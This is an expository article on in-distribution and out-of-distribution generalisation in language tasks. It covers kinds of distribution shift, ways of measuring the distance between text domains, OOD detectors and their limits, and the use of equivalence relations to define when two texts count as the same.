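# In-distribution and out-of-distribution generalisation in natural language tasks

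## What do "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" mean?

In machine learning, generalisation is a model's ability to handle examples that were not in its training data. A model generalises in-distribution (ID) when the new examples come from the same probability distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different one. These terms are much harder to apply to language than to photographs with a fixed list of labels, because almost every sentence is a new string of words, but its individual words, grammar and topic have usually occurred many times before.

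### Distributions over text

A probability distribution over texts assigns every possible text a probability between 0 and 1, and these probabilities sum to 1. An ordinary English sentence has a tiny probability, and the same words in scrambled order have a far smaller one. Nobody can write this distribution down for English. It is an idealisation of the process that produced the texts, such as people posting reviews on a website and a program collecting some of them. The support of the distribution is the set of texts whose probability is above zero.

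Most language tasks pair an input $x$ with an output $y$. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, defines a task as a space of possible inputs, a space of admissible outputs and a distribution $p$ over pairs of the two. In sentiment classification the inputs might be film reviews and the outputs "positive" and "negative". In translation, $p$ gives high probability to pairs of sentences that translate each other. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make a loss $\ell$ small, where the loss measures how far the model's prediction for $x$ lies from $y$. Ideally one would minimise the average loss over the whole distribution,

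$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\;\ell_\theta(x,y),$$

but nobody can average over all possible reviews, so training minimises the average over a finite training set instead:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_\theta(x_i,y_i).$$

Researchers hold back part of the data as a test set to check whether a low average loss on the training data carries over to new examples. If they split the data at random, both parts come from the same distribution $p$, and the loss on the test set estimates the average loss over $p$. The usual guarantees of statistical learning theory assume that the training and test data come from the same distribution.

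"The distribution" can mean either the process that produces the data or the sample drawn from it, and people sometimes disagree about whether an input is OOD only because they are using different meanings. Suppose that a process for collecting documents yields one legal contract in every million, and that a training set of 100,000 documents contains none. A contract in the test set is in-distribution under the first meaning, since the process could have produced it during training, but it is unlike anything in the training set.

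### Covariate, label and concept shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution $p(x,y)$ and the test distribution $q(x,y)$. The joint probability factors in two ways,

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y),$$

and the textbook kinds of shift each change one factor and leave its partner alone.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the correct response to any given input stays the same, so $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$ becomes $q(x)\,p(y\mid x)$. Michel gives the example of a translation system that is trained mostly on news articles and then has to translate social media comments. The comments are more informal, but the task is the same, at least to a human.

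Label shift changes how often each output occurs, so that $p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$ becomes $q(y)\,p(x\mid y)$. Suppose half the messages in a spam filter's training set are spam, compared with one in twenty in a real mailbox, but the spam itself reads the same in both. Label shift suits cases where the output causes the input, as an illness causes symptoms, and Michel notes that methods for handling it are less common in language processing.

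In concept shift, the distribution of inputs stays the same but the correct labels for some inputs change, so $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$ becomes $p(x)\,q(y\mid x)$. For example, the word "queer" can be an insult from one speaker and a self-description from another, so a detector of toxic comments may need to give the same sentence different labels in different communities. A test set can therefore be out-of-distribution even if every text in it also appears in the training data.

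Real cases seldom fit one formula. For example, moving from newspaper text to social media comments changes $p(x)$, and it can also change $p(y\mid x)$ because slang sometimes reverses a word's meaning. *DeepLens* (2023), which presents a tool for finding OOD texts, divides shifts in text differently. Background shift is a change in features that do not vary with the label, such as genre, while semantic shift is a change in features that do bear on the label. For a news topic classifier, it is background shift when the same topics appear in chat messages and semantic shift when a new topic appears.

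### Why "a different distribution" is too broad

Taken literally, the definition "the test distribution differs from the training distribution" is far too broad. Michel gives the extreme case of a two-label task in which the test distribution reverses the labels, so that $q(y\mid x)=1-p(y\mid x)$. This counts as a distribution shift, but a model that scores 95% on the training distribution must score 5% on the test distribution, and no model could do well on both. At the other extreme, a training collection might be 70% American English and 30% British, and the test collection 69% and 31%. These distributions also differ, but for nearly every purpose the difference doesn't matter.

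The definition also doesn't specify what changed, which is what a reader most needs to know. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the standard meaning of OOD but points out that the label does not determine which mechanism changed. The paper concerns agents that learn by trial and reward, but the point holds equally for language, where "the model failed out-of-distribution" might refer to misspellings, a new topic or a new labelling policy. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for detecting OOD images, set out to define the term mathematically and reported that existing work, including the seminal papers, did not define which data count as OOD.

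Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn that the single term "OOD" may lead people to believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. They replace it with four terms: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. There are examples of each in language.

A transformed distribution results from systematically altering the training examples. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) misspells a chosen percentage of the words in TinyStories, with one typo per word. GPT-4 wrote the stories in this corpus, so they presumably had no spelling mistakes. The misspellings are therefore new to a model trained only on the original stories, and the percentage controls the size of the shift.

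Data from a related distribution come from another source but share the task and much of the structure. To test translation systems trained on news and parliamentary proceedings, Michel and his co-workers collected Reddit comments in English, French and Japanese and had them professionally translated. This produced about 1,000 test samples, full of abbreviations, slang, unusual capitalisation and emojis.

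A complement distribution covers what the training distribution leaves out. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (2023) treats the seven most popular classes of a news dataset as in-distribution and the remaining classes as OOD. It also includes reviews of films, hotels and restaurants as a more distant group, and texts in languages other than English as a separate group. RBC Borealis gives the more extreme example of Hungarian text sent to a sentiment classifier trained on English restaurant reviews.

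Researchers construct a synthetic distribution by rule instead of collecting it. This is attractive because they can build in exactly the shift they want to study, as *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) explains. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) uses short letter strings and two operations, F1 and F2. In its example, F1 moves each letter of APPL thirteen places along the alphabet to give NCCY, and F2 then moves the first letter to the end to give CCYN.

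The definition of success depends on the kind of data. A translation system should handle typos and Reddit comments. An English sentiment classifier should not score Hungarian text, and RBC Borealis recommends using a separate system to recognise and reject such inputs. A single figure for "OOD performance" that mixed these cases would mean very little.

The four kinds overlap. The stories with typos, for example, are a transformed distribution, but researchers also built them by rule. Michel notes that for any two distributions, some mapping turns one into the other, so the transformation category is informative only when a simple alteration is the best description of the shift. The four names probably work better as a checklist than as a strict classification. Farquhar and Gal offer a template that researchers can use to state the scope of the shift they consider.

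### The cat and the fnurzle

An image classifier that has learned only to name dog breeds will mislabel a cat, because every label it can give is a dog breed. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) treats this as the well-defined case, in which an image is out-of-distribution (OOD) if its true label is not among the classifier's outputs. A dinosaur is therefore OOD for a model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, none of them dinosaurs. The same paper finds the term ambiguous when the test images are distorted versions of familiar ones, because somebody has to choose the level of distortion at which "OOD" begins.

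A language model has no comparable list of classes. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A user cannot type a token from outside that vocabulary, so only the sequence can be new. One prompt, from an online discussion of this puzzle, defines a "fnurzle" as an object that is pink, round, noisy, corrugated, sparkly, made of glass and 2.5 inches across, and asks what will happen if someone standing in a living room lets go of one. The model replied that the fnurzle would probably shatter when it hit the floor, perhaps with some noise.

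Almost certainly, nobody had written that string before, and adding more adjectives would make it even more likely to be new. Strings that are new in this sense are easy to produce because there are so many possible ones. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ sequences of length 20, while a training collection of ten trillion tokens contains at most $10^{13}$ of them. Most of the possible sequences are gibberish, but there are still more sensible ones than a model could have read.

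If any new string counted as OOD, almost every prompt of any length would be OOD, and if familiar tokens were enough to make an input ID, nothing would be OOD. A useful boundary lies between these extremes, and its position depends on which similarities between texts count. The fnurzle prompt is a new string and contains one new word, but its grammar, its pattern of defining a term and then asking about it, and the knowledge of glass it requires are all familiar. The central problem of generalisation in language is which of these features should decide whether a prompt is ID, and whether anything in the data or the model can settle that choice. The usual substitute for an answer is a change of "domain", a loose label for topic, genre or style. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) calls the boundary between ID and OOD blurry for models trained on web-scale text.

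The notion of an equivalence relation helps make the problem precise. Such a relation is reflexive (everything bears it to itself), symmetric (if A bears it to B, then B bears it to A) and transitive (if A bears it to B and B to C, then A bears it to C). Any equivalence relation sorts items into classes that do not overlap. For example, "has the same number of words as" sorts sentences by length. "Differs by at most one word from" is not transitive, because a chain of one-word changes can lead from a weather report to a love letter, so a vague sense of similarity does not by itself yield a boundary.

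Compositional generalisation means correctly handling new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a model might be trained on the letter operations F1 twice, F1 then F2, and F2 then F1, and then be tested on F2 twice, which turns APPL into PLAP. Because both steps are familiar but the pair is new, *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* puts compositional cases in their own category, separate from in-distribution, partially out-of-distribution and out-of-distribution cases.

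### Equal test loss, different behaviour

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that training a model until its in-distribution (ID) test loss is as low as it can go would still leave open how the model behaves out of distribution. Much of the theory of deep learning studies what they call the interpolation regime, where a model fits its training data almost perfectly and the question is whether it will also do well on an ID test. Large language models do well on both, so they prefer to study the "saturation regime", a term from earlier work, where the test loss has also reached its minimum and many different models share that minimum.

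The reason lies in how the loss weighs inputs. A language model $q$ predicts each token from those before it, and the amount by which its expected loss exceeds the minimum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution $p$, which breaks up token by token:

$$\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,q]=\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{x_{1:i-1}\sim p}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1})\,\big\|\,q(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1})\big].$$

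A model's score weights each opening $x_{1:i-1}$ by its probability under $p$. An opening outside the support has probability zero, so the way the model continues it does not affect the score.

Reizinger and colleagues show this with a very small language, in which every string is a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's. It has two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a follows a b. The opening "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in training, but a model can still follow the first by adding "bb". They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on this language and gave it rule-breaking openings of eight letters. Averaged over 20 training runs, it balanced the letters in 43.7% of cases, compared with zero before training. They then trained two more models with an extra term in the loss, which supplied helpful data to one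 and poisoned data to the other. All three models reached the same minimal test loss, but their rates of balancing the letters differed widely. The researchers attribute the 43.7% to inductive biases, the tendencies of an architecture and a training procedure to settle on some solutions rather than others.

Natural language differs from this case because hardly any string of English has a probability of exactly zero, but the paper also has a result for openings that are merely very rare. The result is about in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt. For one idealised family of training distributions that supports this ability, the paper proves that another distribution can be arbitrarily close to the original in KL divergence and still give the wrong answer, provided the prompts are long enough. The proof alters only sequences that end in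 such prompts, and their total probability shrinks towards zero as the prompts get longer.

This proves that such a distribution exists, not that ordinary training would ever arrive at one. The letter experiment gives some reason to think that training often favours the regular continuation over an arbitrary one. How often it does so for a given model and kind of input is an empirical question, and we cannot settle it with an in-distribution test score.

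## Can the boundary of a text domain be identified or measured?

The most literal boundary is the support of the training distribution, which is the set of inputs with probability above zero. Any input outside this set is out-of-distribution. The support of a distribution over text cannot be observed, because researchers have only a sample from the distribution, and that sample contains almost none of the possible sentences of ordinary length.

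Most of the $10^{94}$ token sequences counted earlier are gibberish, so suppose instead that each position in a 20-word sentence has only 10 plausible words, given the words before it. That still allows $10^{20}$ different sentences. A corpus of $10^{13}$ words has at most $10^{13}$ places where a 20-word sequence can begin. So even if the corpus never repeated itself, it would contain at most

$$\frac{10^{13}}{10^{20}}=10^{-7}$$

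of the possible sentences, or one in ten million. People do reuse stock phrases, so the chance that a given new sentence already occurs in the corpus is higher than this figure suggests. Still, the absence of a sentence from the corpus is almost no evidence that it lies outside the support. A language model doesn't reveal the edge of the support either, since the usual way of turning its outputs into probabilities gives every sequence of tokens a probability above zero.

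In practice, therefore, researchers usually appeal to something coarser than the exact string, the domain of a text.

### Do readers agree on domains?

*Can Humans Identify Domains?* (Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can recognise a domain from the text alone. It used GUM, a corpus of English from 11 kinds of source, including fiction, interviews, textbooks and video blogs, and treated the kind of source as the correct genre. Twelve paid annotators labelled 9,124 single sentences and 1,796 five-sentence passages, with three annotators for each item. They chose a genre and a topic for each item, and could answer that it had no topic. The topics came from the Dewey Decimal library classification, which has 10 broad topics, such as science, and 100 narrower ones, such as astronomy.

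Raw agreement is a poor guide here, because people who guess will sometimes agree. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{\bar P-\bar P_e}{1-\bar P_e}.$$

$\bar P$ is the share of annotator pairs who agree, averaged over items. $\bar P_e$ is the share who would agree if everyone picked labels at random, with each label keeping its overall frequency. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If all 11 genres were equally common, chance agreement would be about 9%, and a kappa of 0.53 would mean that two annotators agreed on about 57% of the items.

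| Labels | Kappa, single sentences | Kappa, five-sentence passages |
|---|---|---|
| 11 genres | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| 10 topics | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 100 topics | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 topics (smaller sample) | 0.32 | 0.26 |

Some of the disagreement over genre comes from a lack of context. The annotators' majority vote matched the recorded genre for 67.7% of single sentences and 81.1% of five-sentence passages. All three annotators labelled "Is that all that's left?" as conversation when it came from fiction, which is reasonable because fiction contains conversation. But even with five sentences, annotators often confused academic writing, biographies and textbooks.

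Extra context did not help with topics in the same way. For single sentences, much of the agreement between annotators was that there was no topic. With longer passages, they found more topics and their choices spread over more labels.

These figures are well above chance, so domains are real, but they also suggest that people can't always identify a sentence's domain just by reading it. People agree less when the labels are finer, and Barrett and colleagues conclude that a continuous space may describe genre and topic better than separate categories.

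They also trained a language model, DeBERTa, to predict the recorded genre. It reached 73.2% accuracy on sentences and 89.5% on passages, on a different portion of the data. The comparison favours the model, because it was trained on the correct labels, while the annotators didn't know that correct labels existed. But it shows that texts contain traces of their source that a classifier can use where readers disagree.

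### Varieties instead of domains

The idea of a continuous space predates this experiment. Plank (2016) asked why researchers regard newspaper text as more standard than other kinds in *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP*. The *Wall Street Journal* became the benchmark for many language tasks, which made social media look like a deviation. If the field had started a few decades later, newspaper headlines might have looked like bad English instead.

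Plank proposed a "variety space", whose many dimensions are the ways language and its annotation can vary. A corpus is a sample from some region of this space. Ramponi and Plank (2020), in *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP*, therefore suggest the term "variety" instead of "domain", which they note has no agreed meaning in the field.

The advantage of a variety space is that two texts can be close along one dimension and far apart along another, instead of simply being in the same domain or not. For example, a recipe and a laboratory protocol both give instructions in order, but they differ in vocabulary and formality. Academic writing, biography and textbooks would likewise be neighbouring regions of the space.

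The drawback of a variety space is that it has no natural borders, because similarity is not transitive and a chain of similar texts can connect very dissimilar ones. No one has listed the dimensions of the space or said how much each should count. The space also needs a distance measure to be useful.

### How to measure a distance between texts

The cheapest distances compare word counts. Take the most frequent words in two corpora and compute how often each occurs, which gives two distributions $P$ and $Q$. With $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$ as their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

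$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}[P\,\|\,M]+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}[Q\,\|\,M].$$

It is zero when the frequencies are identical. Unlike KL divergence, it gives the same value in both directions and stays finite when a word occurs in only one corpus.

Another approach trains a classifier to tell the corpora apart. The theoretical quantity behind it is the $\mathcal H$-divergence, which depends on the best classifier $h$ in some family $\mathcal H$:

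$$2\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\Big|\Pr_{x\sim p}[h(x)=1]-\Pr_{x\sim q}[h(x)=1]\Big|.$$

Finding the best classifier is intractable, so researchers settle for one they can train. They pool unlabelled texts from both corpora, mark each text with its origin, train a classifier to predict the origin, and measure its error rate $\epsilon$. The proxy $\mathcal A$-distance, in the form that *Investigating Generalization in Neural Networks under Optimally Evolved Training Perturbations* (2020) gives, is then

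$$\hat d_{\mathcal A}=2(1-2\epsilon).$$

A classifier that can only guess has an error rate of 0.5, which makes the distance 0. An error rate of 0.1 gives 1.6 and a perfect classifier gives 2.

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model trained on the source data. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_{\mathrm{LM}}(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})\Big).$$

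If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Perplexity can be computed for a single text, so researchers can use it to flag individual inputs as well as to compare corpora.

Finally, some measures use distances between embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a neural network represents a text. A common method is to run each text through a pretrained model and average the vectors in its last layer. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two such vectors. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) maps two collections of vectors into a richer space and measures the distance between their averages. CORAL compares how the vectors' coordinates vary together in each collection.

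### Does distance predict a fall in accuracy?

Theory gives some reason to hope that a domain's boundary can be measured. A theorem by Ben-David and co-workers shows that a classifier's error in a new domain is at most the sum of its error in the old domain, the divergence between the two domains, and the lowest combined error that any single classifier can achieve on both. Because this is only an upper limit, accuracy may fall sharply when the divergence is large, but it doesn't have to.

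Ramesh Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Divergences*, tested 12 measures on 130 pairings of a training domain with a test domain. They trained DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to label parts of speech, to find names and to classify sentiment. For each task they correlated the distance between the domains with the fall in performance. Here are some of the results:

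| Measure | Parts of speech | Names | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Proxy $\mathcal A$-distance | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| MMD (one of four versions) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| CORAL | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Cosine distance | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

No measure is best for every task, and the popular cosine distance is close to useless here. Word counts do surprisingly well compared with more elaborate measures. This makes sense for part-of-speech tagging, where many errors come from words that were not in the training data. The highest correlation was 0.72, on sentiment. If these are ordinary linear correlations, the best measure for each task accounts for about half of the variation in the performance drop on sentiment and about a quarter on the other two tasks. The comparison left out cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, because earlier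 work had found it ineffective for such tasks.

Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues also tested the common assumption that each dataset is its own domain. They computed silhouette scores, which compare a text's distance from its own dataset with its distance from the nearest other one. Well-separated datasets would score close to 1. Almost every score was slightly below zero, which means that many texts were at least as close to another dataset as to their own. Sentiment data scored best under the Jensen–Shannon divergence, at only 0.02.

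Elsahar and Gallé (2019), in *To Annotate or Not?*, tried to predict how much a model's accuracy falls on a new domain. For sentiment, they used 23 kinds of review, which gave 506 ordered pairs of training and test domains. For each trained model, they fitted a line relating the known fall in accuracy on several labelled domains to those domains' distance from the training domain. They then used the line to predict the fall on another domain from its unlabelled texts. Always guessing the average fall gave a mean error of 5.2 percentage points. Using the proxy $\mathcal A$-distance reduced this to 2.5, and a variant that compares the sentiment model's internal representations instead of the texts themselves reduced it to about 2.2.

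That is good enough to be useful, and as few as three labelled domains gave acceptable predictions. But the relation between distance and accuracy varied with the source domain, so a given distance doesn't correspond to a fixed drop in accuracy. On part-of-speech tagging, predictions from the ordinary proxy distance were slightly worse than guessing the average.

Elsahar and Gallé then added one marker word to the start of every source review and a different one to every target review. The markers are unrelated to sentiment but make a review's origin trivial to predict. The proxy distance rose to its maximum for every pair and predicted no better than the average. The variant on internal representations did no better overall, though it still worked when the sentiment model was deep enough. Measures based on the drop in the sentiment model's confidence kept a mean error below 3 points.

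The markers are artificial, but real text contains similar features. Newsgroup messages contain a "To:" line, which makes them very easy to distinguish from news articles but is probably irrelevant to finding names in them. A distance measure that counts every difference will still count this one. We need to know the task to decide which differences should count, and a general-purpose distance doesn't take the task into account.

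A fall in accuracy between domains is an imperfect measure of domain shift because one domain may be harder than the other. Suppose a model trained on book reviews scores 95% on book reviews and 85% on tweets, while a model trained on tweets scores 86% on tweets. Nine of the ten lost points reflect the difficulty of tweets, and only one reflects the move between domains. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) separates these components and reports that the difference in difficulty strongly predicts the fall from the source score, whereas domain divergence better predicts the shortfall against a model trained in the target domain. Some of the weak correlations between distance and accuracy may therefore result from using the fall from the source score instead of this shortfall.

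### Which detector finds which shift?

A deployed system often has to decide whether a single incoming text is OOD. A detector gives the text a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The standard measure of a detector's performance is the AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen OOD text as more OOD than a randomly chosen ID text. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

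Arora, Huang and He (2021) explain in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* why different detectors succeed on different data. They too distinguish background shift from semantic shift, and write $\phi_b$ for an input's background features and $\phi_s$ for its semantic features. In a film review, for example, "movie" is a background feature and "beautifully" is a semantic one.

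One family of detectors relies on the classifier's confidence, usually the probability of its most likely label. Assuming that the two kinds of feature are independent, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p(\phi_b)\,p(\phi_s\mid y)\,p(y)\;\propto\;p(\phi_s\mid y)\,p(y).$$

The background term is the same for every label, so it cancels out, and a pure background shift cannot change an ideal classifier's confidence. Perplexity depends on both background and semantic features, which helps detect background shift, but irrelevant variation can hide a small semantic change.

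Arora, Huang and He compared two ways to detect out-of-distribution text: the confidence of a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier and the perplexity computed by a fine-tuned GPT-2. They tested both on 14 pairs of datasets. For the two pairs with semantic shift, they trained on a few classes and tested on the rest. Confidence did better on both, with AUROCs of 78.9% against 60.2% for perplexity on news topics and 88.8% against 75.4% on encyclopedia entries. Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 pairs with background shift, often by a wide margin.

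However, a high detection score does not mean that the classifier is less accurate on the OOD text. With short film reviews from the SST-2 dataset as the training data and Yelp business reviews as the OOD data, perplexity detected OOD text with an AUROC of 98.7%. Yet the sentiment classifier was slightly more accurate on Yelp (94.4%) than on SST-2 (93.8%), so a system that refused every flagged text would have discarded correct answers.

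By contrast, a model trained on SNLI lost 22.6 points of accuracy on RTE. Both are datasets for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Perplexity separated them with an AUROC of 94.6%, so two shifts that are about equally easy to detect can have opposite consequences.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) later introduced a detector that needs only the classifier's weights. It measures how sharply a text's representation would change from one layer to the next if the input to that layer changed slightly. On the shift from SST-2 to Yelp, it achieved AUROCs of 62.7% and 59.4% with two classifiers, compared with 54.3% and 43.0% for the confidence baseline. The 43.0% is below 50%, which means that the second classifier was usually more confident on the OOD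 texts. The researchers suspect that Yelp's longer reviews contain more clues to sentiment. On a semantic shift between newsgroup topics, their method did worse than confidence, which fits the earlier pattern. Perplexity had done far better on SST-2 and Yelp, but it requires a second model fitted to the training data.

The distinction between background and semantic features is not always fixed. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes "biased" features, which predict the label in the training data but not in general. For example, annotators writing contradictions for an inference dataset often negated a sentence, so words like "never" came to predict the label "contradiction". Such a word is a semantic feature for that dataset but a background feature for the task as people understand it. The survey also counts a misspelling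 of "wonderful" as a semantic shift, since it can turn a word that signals sentiment into one the model has never seen. Arora, Huang and He found that both families of detector generally failed on datasets designed to expose reliance on biased features.

### Do detectors measure the right thing?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better detectors would not remove the mismatch between detection and accuracy. A classifier that has learned to separate cats from dogs need not learn what distinguishes both from aeroplanes. If an aeroplane shares a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may label it as one of them with high confidence. Confidence reflects uncertainty about which known label applies, so it can also be low for an ordinary but ambiguous ID input.

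Methods that use a model's internal features flag an input whose features lie far from those of the training data, but an OOD input's features may overlap with the familiar ones. Even when some features separate the two groups, choosing them requires knowing what the OOD data look like. In experiments on images, the features that best detected one OOD dataset did worse on others.

Perplexity might seem to escape the objection, because it estimates the probability of the input itself. But the quantity we want is the probability that an input $x$ came from somewhere else, and by Bayes' rule

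$$p(\mathrm{OOD}\mid x)\;\propto\;\frac{p(x\mid\mathrm{OOD})}{p(x)}.$$

Here $p(x)$ is the density of the inputs, and a model of the training data gives no information about the numerator. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which ID data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD data follow an identical curve centred on 2. The best model of the ID data is centred on 0, so −2 and 2 are equally suspicious under it, though only 2 is likely to be OOD. Under a very inaccurate model, centred far to the left, points are more suspicious the further right they lie, which is the best possible ordering. Calculating the AUROC for this example gives about 92% for the inaccurate model and 86% for the accurate one.

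Most of their experiments concern images, but in one language experiment they trained BART, a pretrained language model, on the inference dataset MultiNLI and set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of its ID examples. The same threshold accepted over 95% of the examples from SNLI and over 92% of those from QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences, so confidence clearly failed to reveal the source of a text. It is less clear that this failure matters in practice for SNLI. Arora, Huang and He found that a different model trained on MultiNLI lost only 4.4 points on SNLI, so high confidence there may often be justified.

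The best defence of detectors comes from Jelenić and colleagues, who grant that no score can separate ID from OOD perfectly but hold that even reasonable attempts can be valuable. That seems right if we know roughly what kind of shift to look for, since confidence helps detect unseen news topics and perplexity helps detect a change of source. The 2025 critique applies most strongly to detectors meant to recognise OOD inputs in general.

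Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether the aim is to detect a shift or to generalise across it. These aims can conflict. In an image experiment, training a classifier to be uncertain about a set of outliers lowered its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by over 10%. Li and colleagues also considered adding an "anything else" class, which works if its examples resemble the OOD inputs that appear later, but such examples are often unavailable in advance.

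### Shifts that the features leave out

Suppose, then, that we give up on flagging individual texts and just want to estimate a model's average loss on a new distribution. We have labelled texts from the training distribution $p$ and unlabelled texts from the new distribution $q$. If only the inputs have shifted, importance weighting gives the answer:

$$\mathbb E_q[\ell]=\mathbb E_p\!\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell\right].$$

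Reweighting gives a training example more weight if its kind is more common in the new data than in the old, and less weight if it is rarer. Suppose slang occurs in 10% of the old texts and 50% of the new ones, and a classifier errs on 20% of texts with slang and 5% of the others. Its error rate on the old data is 6.5%, and reweighting predicts 12.5% on the new data. The method requires the support of $p$ to include the support of $q$, meaning that every text that can occur under $q$ must have a probability above zero under $p$.

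The ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ is impossible to estimate for whole texts, since hardly any text occurs twice. Researchers therefore estimate it from a numerical representation $h(x)$ of the text. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) point out that this doesn't correct for differences in anything $h(x)$ leaves out. It may omit something in the text, and it can't include facts about the writer or annotator that left no trace there. In the slang example, sarcasm might also be more common in the new texts. If $h(x)$ captures slang but not sarcasm, the 20% error rate for slang no longer holds, and reweighting by slang can't correct it.

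Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Lin and colleagues start from a common refinement of reweighting, which adds a second model that predicts the loss, and adapt an existing result to bound the remaining error:

$$\big|\text{adjusted loss}-\text{true loss}\big|\;\le\;\rho\,C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu.$$

Two of these terms can be estimated from the data. $\sigma$ is large when the observed features predict the loss poorly, and $\nu$ is large when the weights are very uneven. The other three describe the omitted variables: how much they would add to the prediction of the loss ($C_Y$), how much they would change the weights ($C_D$), and how closely these two effects coincide ($\rho$). An analyst can't compute these three from the observed features alone, and so has to assume values and see how bad the worst case becomes.

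Lin and colleagues ran a test on GPT-4.1, with competition problems from the MATH dataset as the old distribution and altered versions as the new one. The simple alterations change surface details such as the numbers, and the hard ones change the logic of the solution. In both cases the adjusted estimate was more optimistic than the true performance, and the gap was larger for the hard versions. Assuming stronger omitted variables eventually lowered the worst-case figure to the true one. But a sufficiently pessimistic bound will always reach the true figure, so the bound is a useful forecast only if one can choose how strong to assume the omitted variables are without knowing the true performance.

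A side result shows that the measured distance depends on the representation used. The square of $\nu$ is 1 when the two distributions do not differ in the chosen representation. For MATH and the hard versions, it was close to 1 with nearly all of the simpler representations, including one from the older language model BERT, even though the problems required different reasoning. It was much larger with GPT-4.1's own representation. A small distance can therefore mean either that two sets of texts are alike or that the chosen features do not capture what changed.

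Lin and colleagues also trained models to do well under the worst case. In one dataset, readers rated how positive sentences were, and the shift was defined by how positive the writer had meant to be. In a second test, they moved a hate speech classifier from Reddit to Gab, another social media site. Allowing for omitted variables improved performance on both. The best assumed value of $\rho C_Y C_D$ was about 0.8 for the writers' intentions and about 0.06 for the move to Gab, and more pessimistic values eventually made performance worse. To choose a plausible value in advance, the researchers treated a richer representation as if it were the full text and measured what the poorer one left out. This gives some idea of the scale, but it cannot account for anything that both representations miss.

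## Which texts should count as equivalent?

Any distance between two collections of texts depends on the features it uses. An equivalence relation makes the choice of features explicit by specifying which texts count as the same. Once we choose a relation, "the same distribution" has an exact meaning.

### Distributions over classes of texts

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, apply this idea to a language model's answers. They group answers that mean the same thing and give each group the total probability of its members. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France replies "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The first two answers differ only in wording, so grouping them gives 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London. The entropy of the distribution, which measures how spread out it is, falls from 0.94 to 0.33.

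The same step works for training and test data. The definition below is a reconstruction along these lines, not a standard one. Let $\sim$ be an equivalence relation on texts, and let $[x]$ be the class of all texts equivalent to $x$. The probability of a class $c$ under the training distribution $p$ is

$$p(c)=\sum_{x\in c}p(x),$$

and likewise for the test distribution $q$. There is no shift relative to $\sim$ if $p(c)=q(c)$ for every class $c$. A test text $x$ is new relative to $\sim$ if $p([x])=0$. Since nobody knows $p$ for natural text, in practice one checks whether the training set contains any member of the class, which can make a rare class look like an impossible one.

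Suppose a model has trained only on "The cat chased the dog". Whether two other sentences are new to it depends on the relation:

| Two texts are equivalent if they... | "The dog was chased by the cat" | "The dog chased the cat" |
|---|---|---|
| are the same string | new | new |
| have the same meaning | familiar | new |
| use the same words equally often | new | familiar |
| have the same topic | familiar | familiar |

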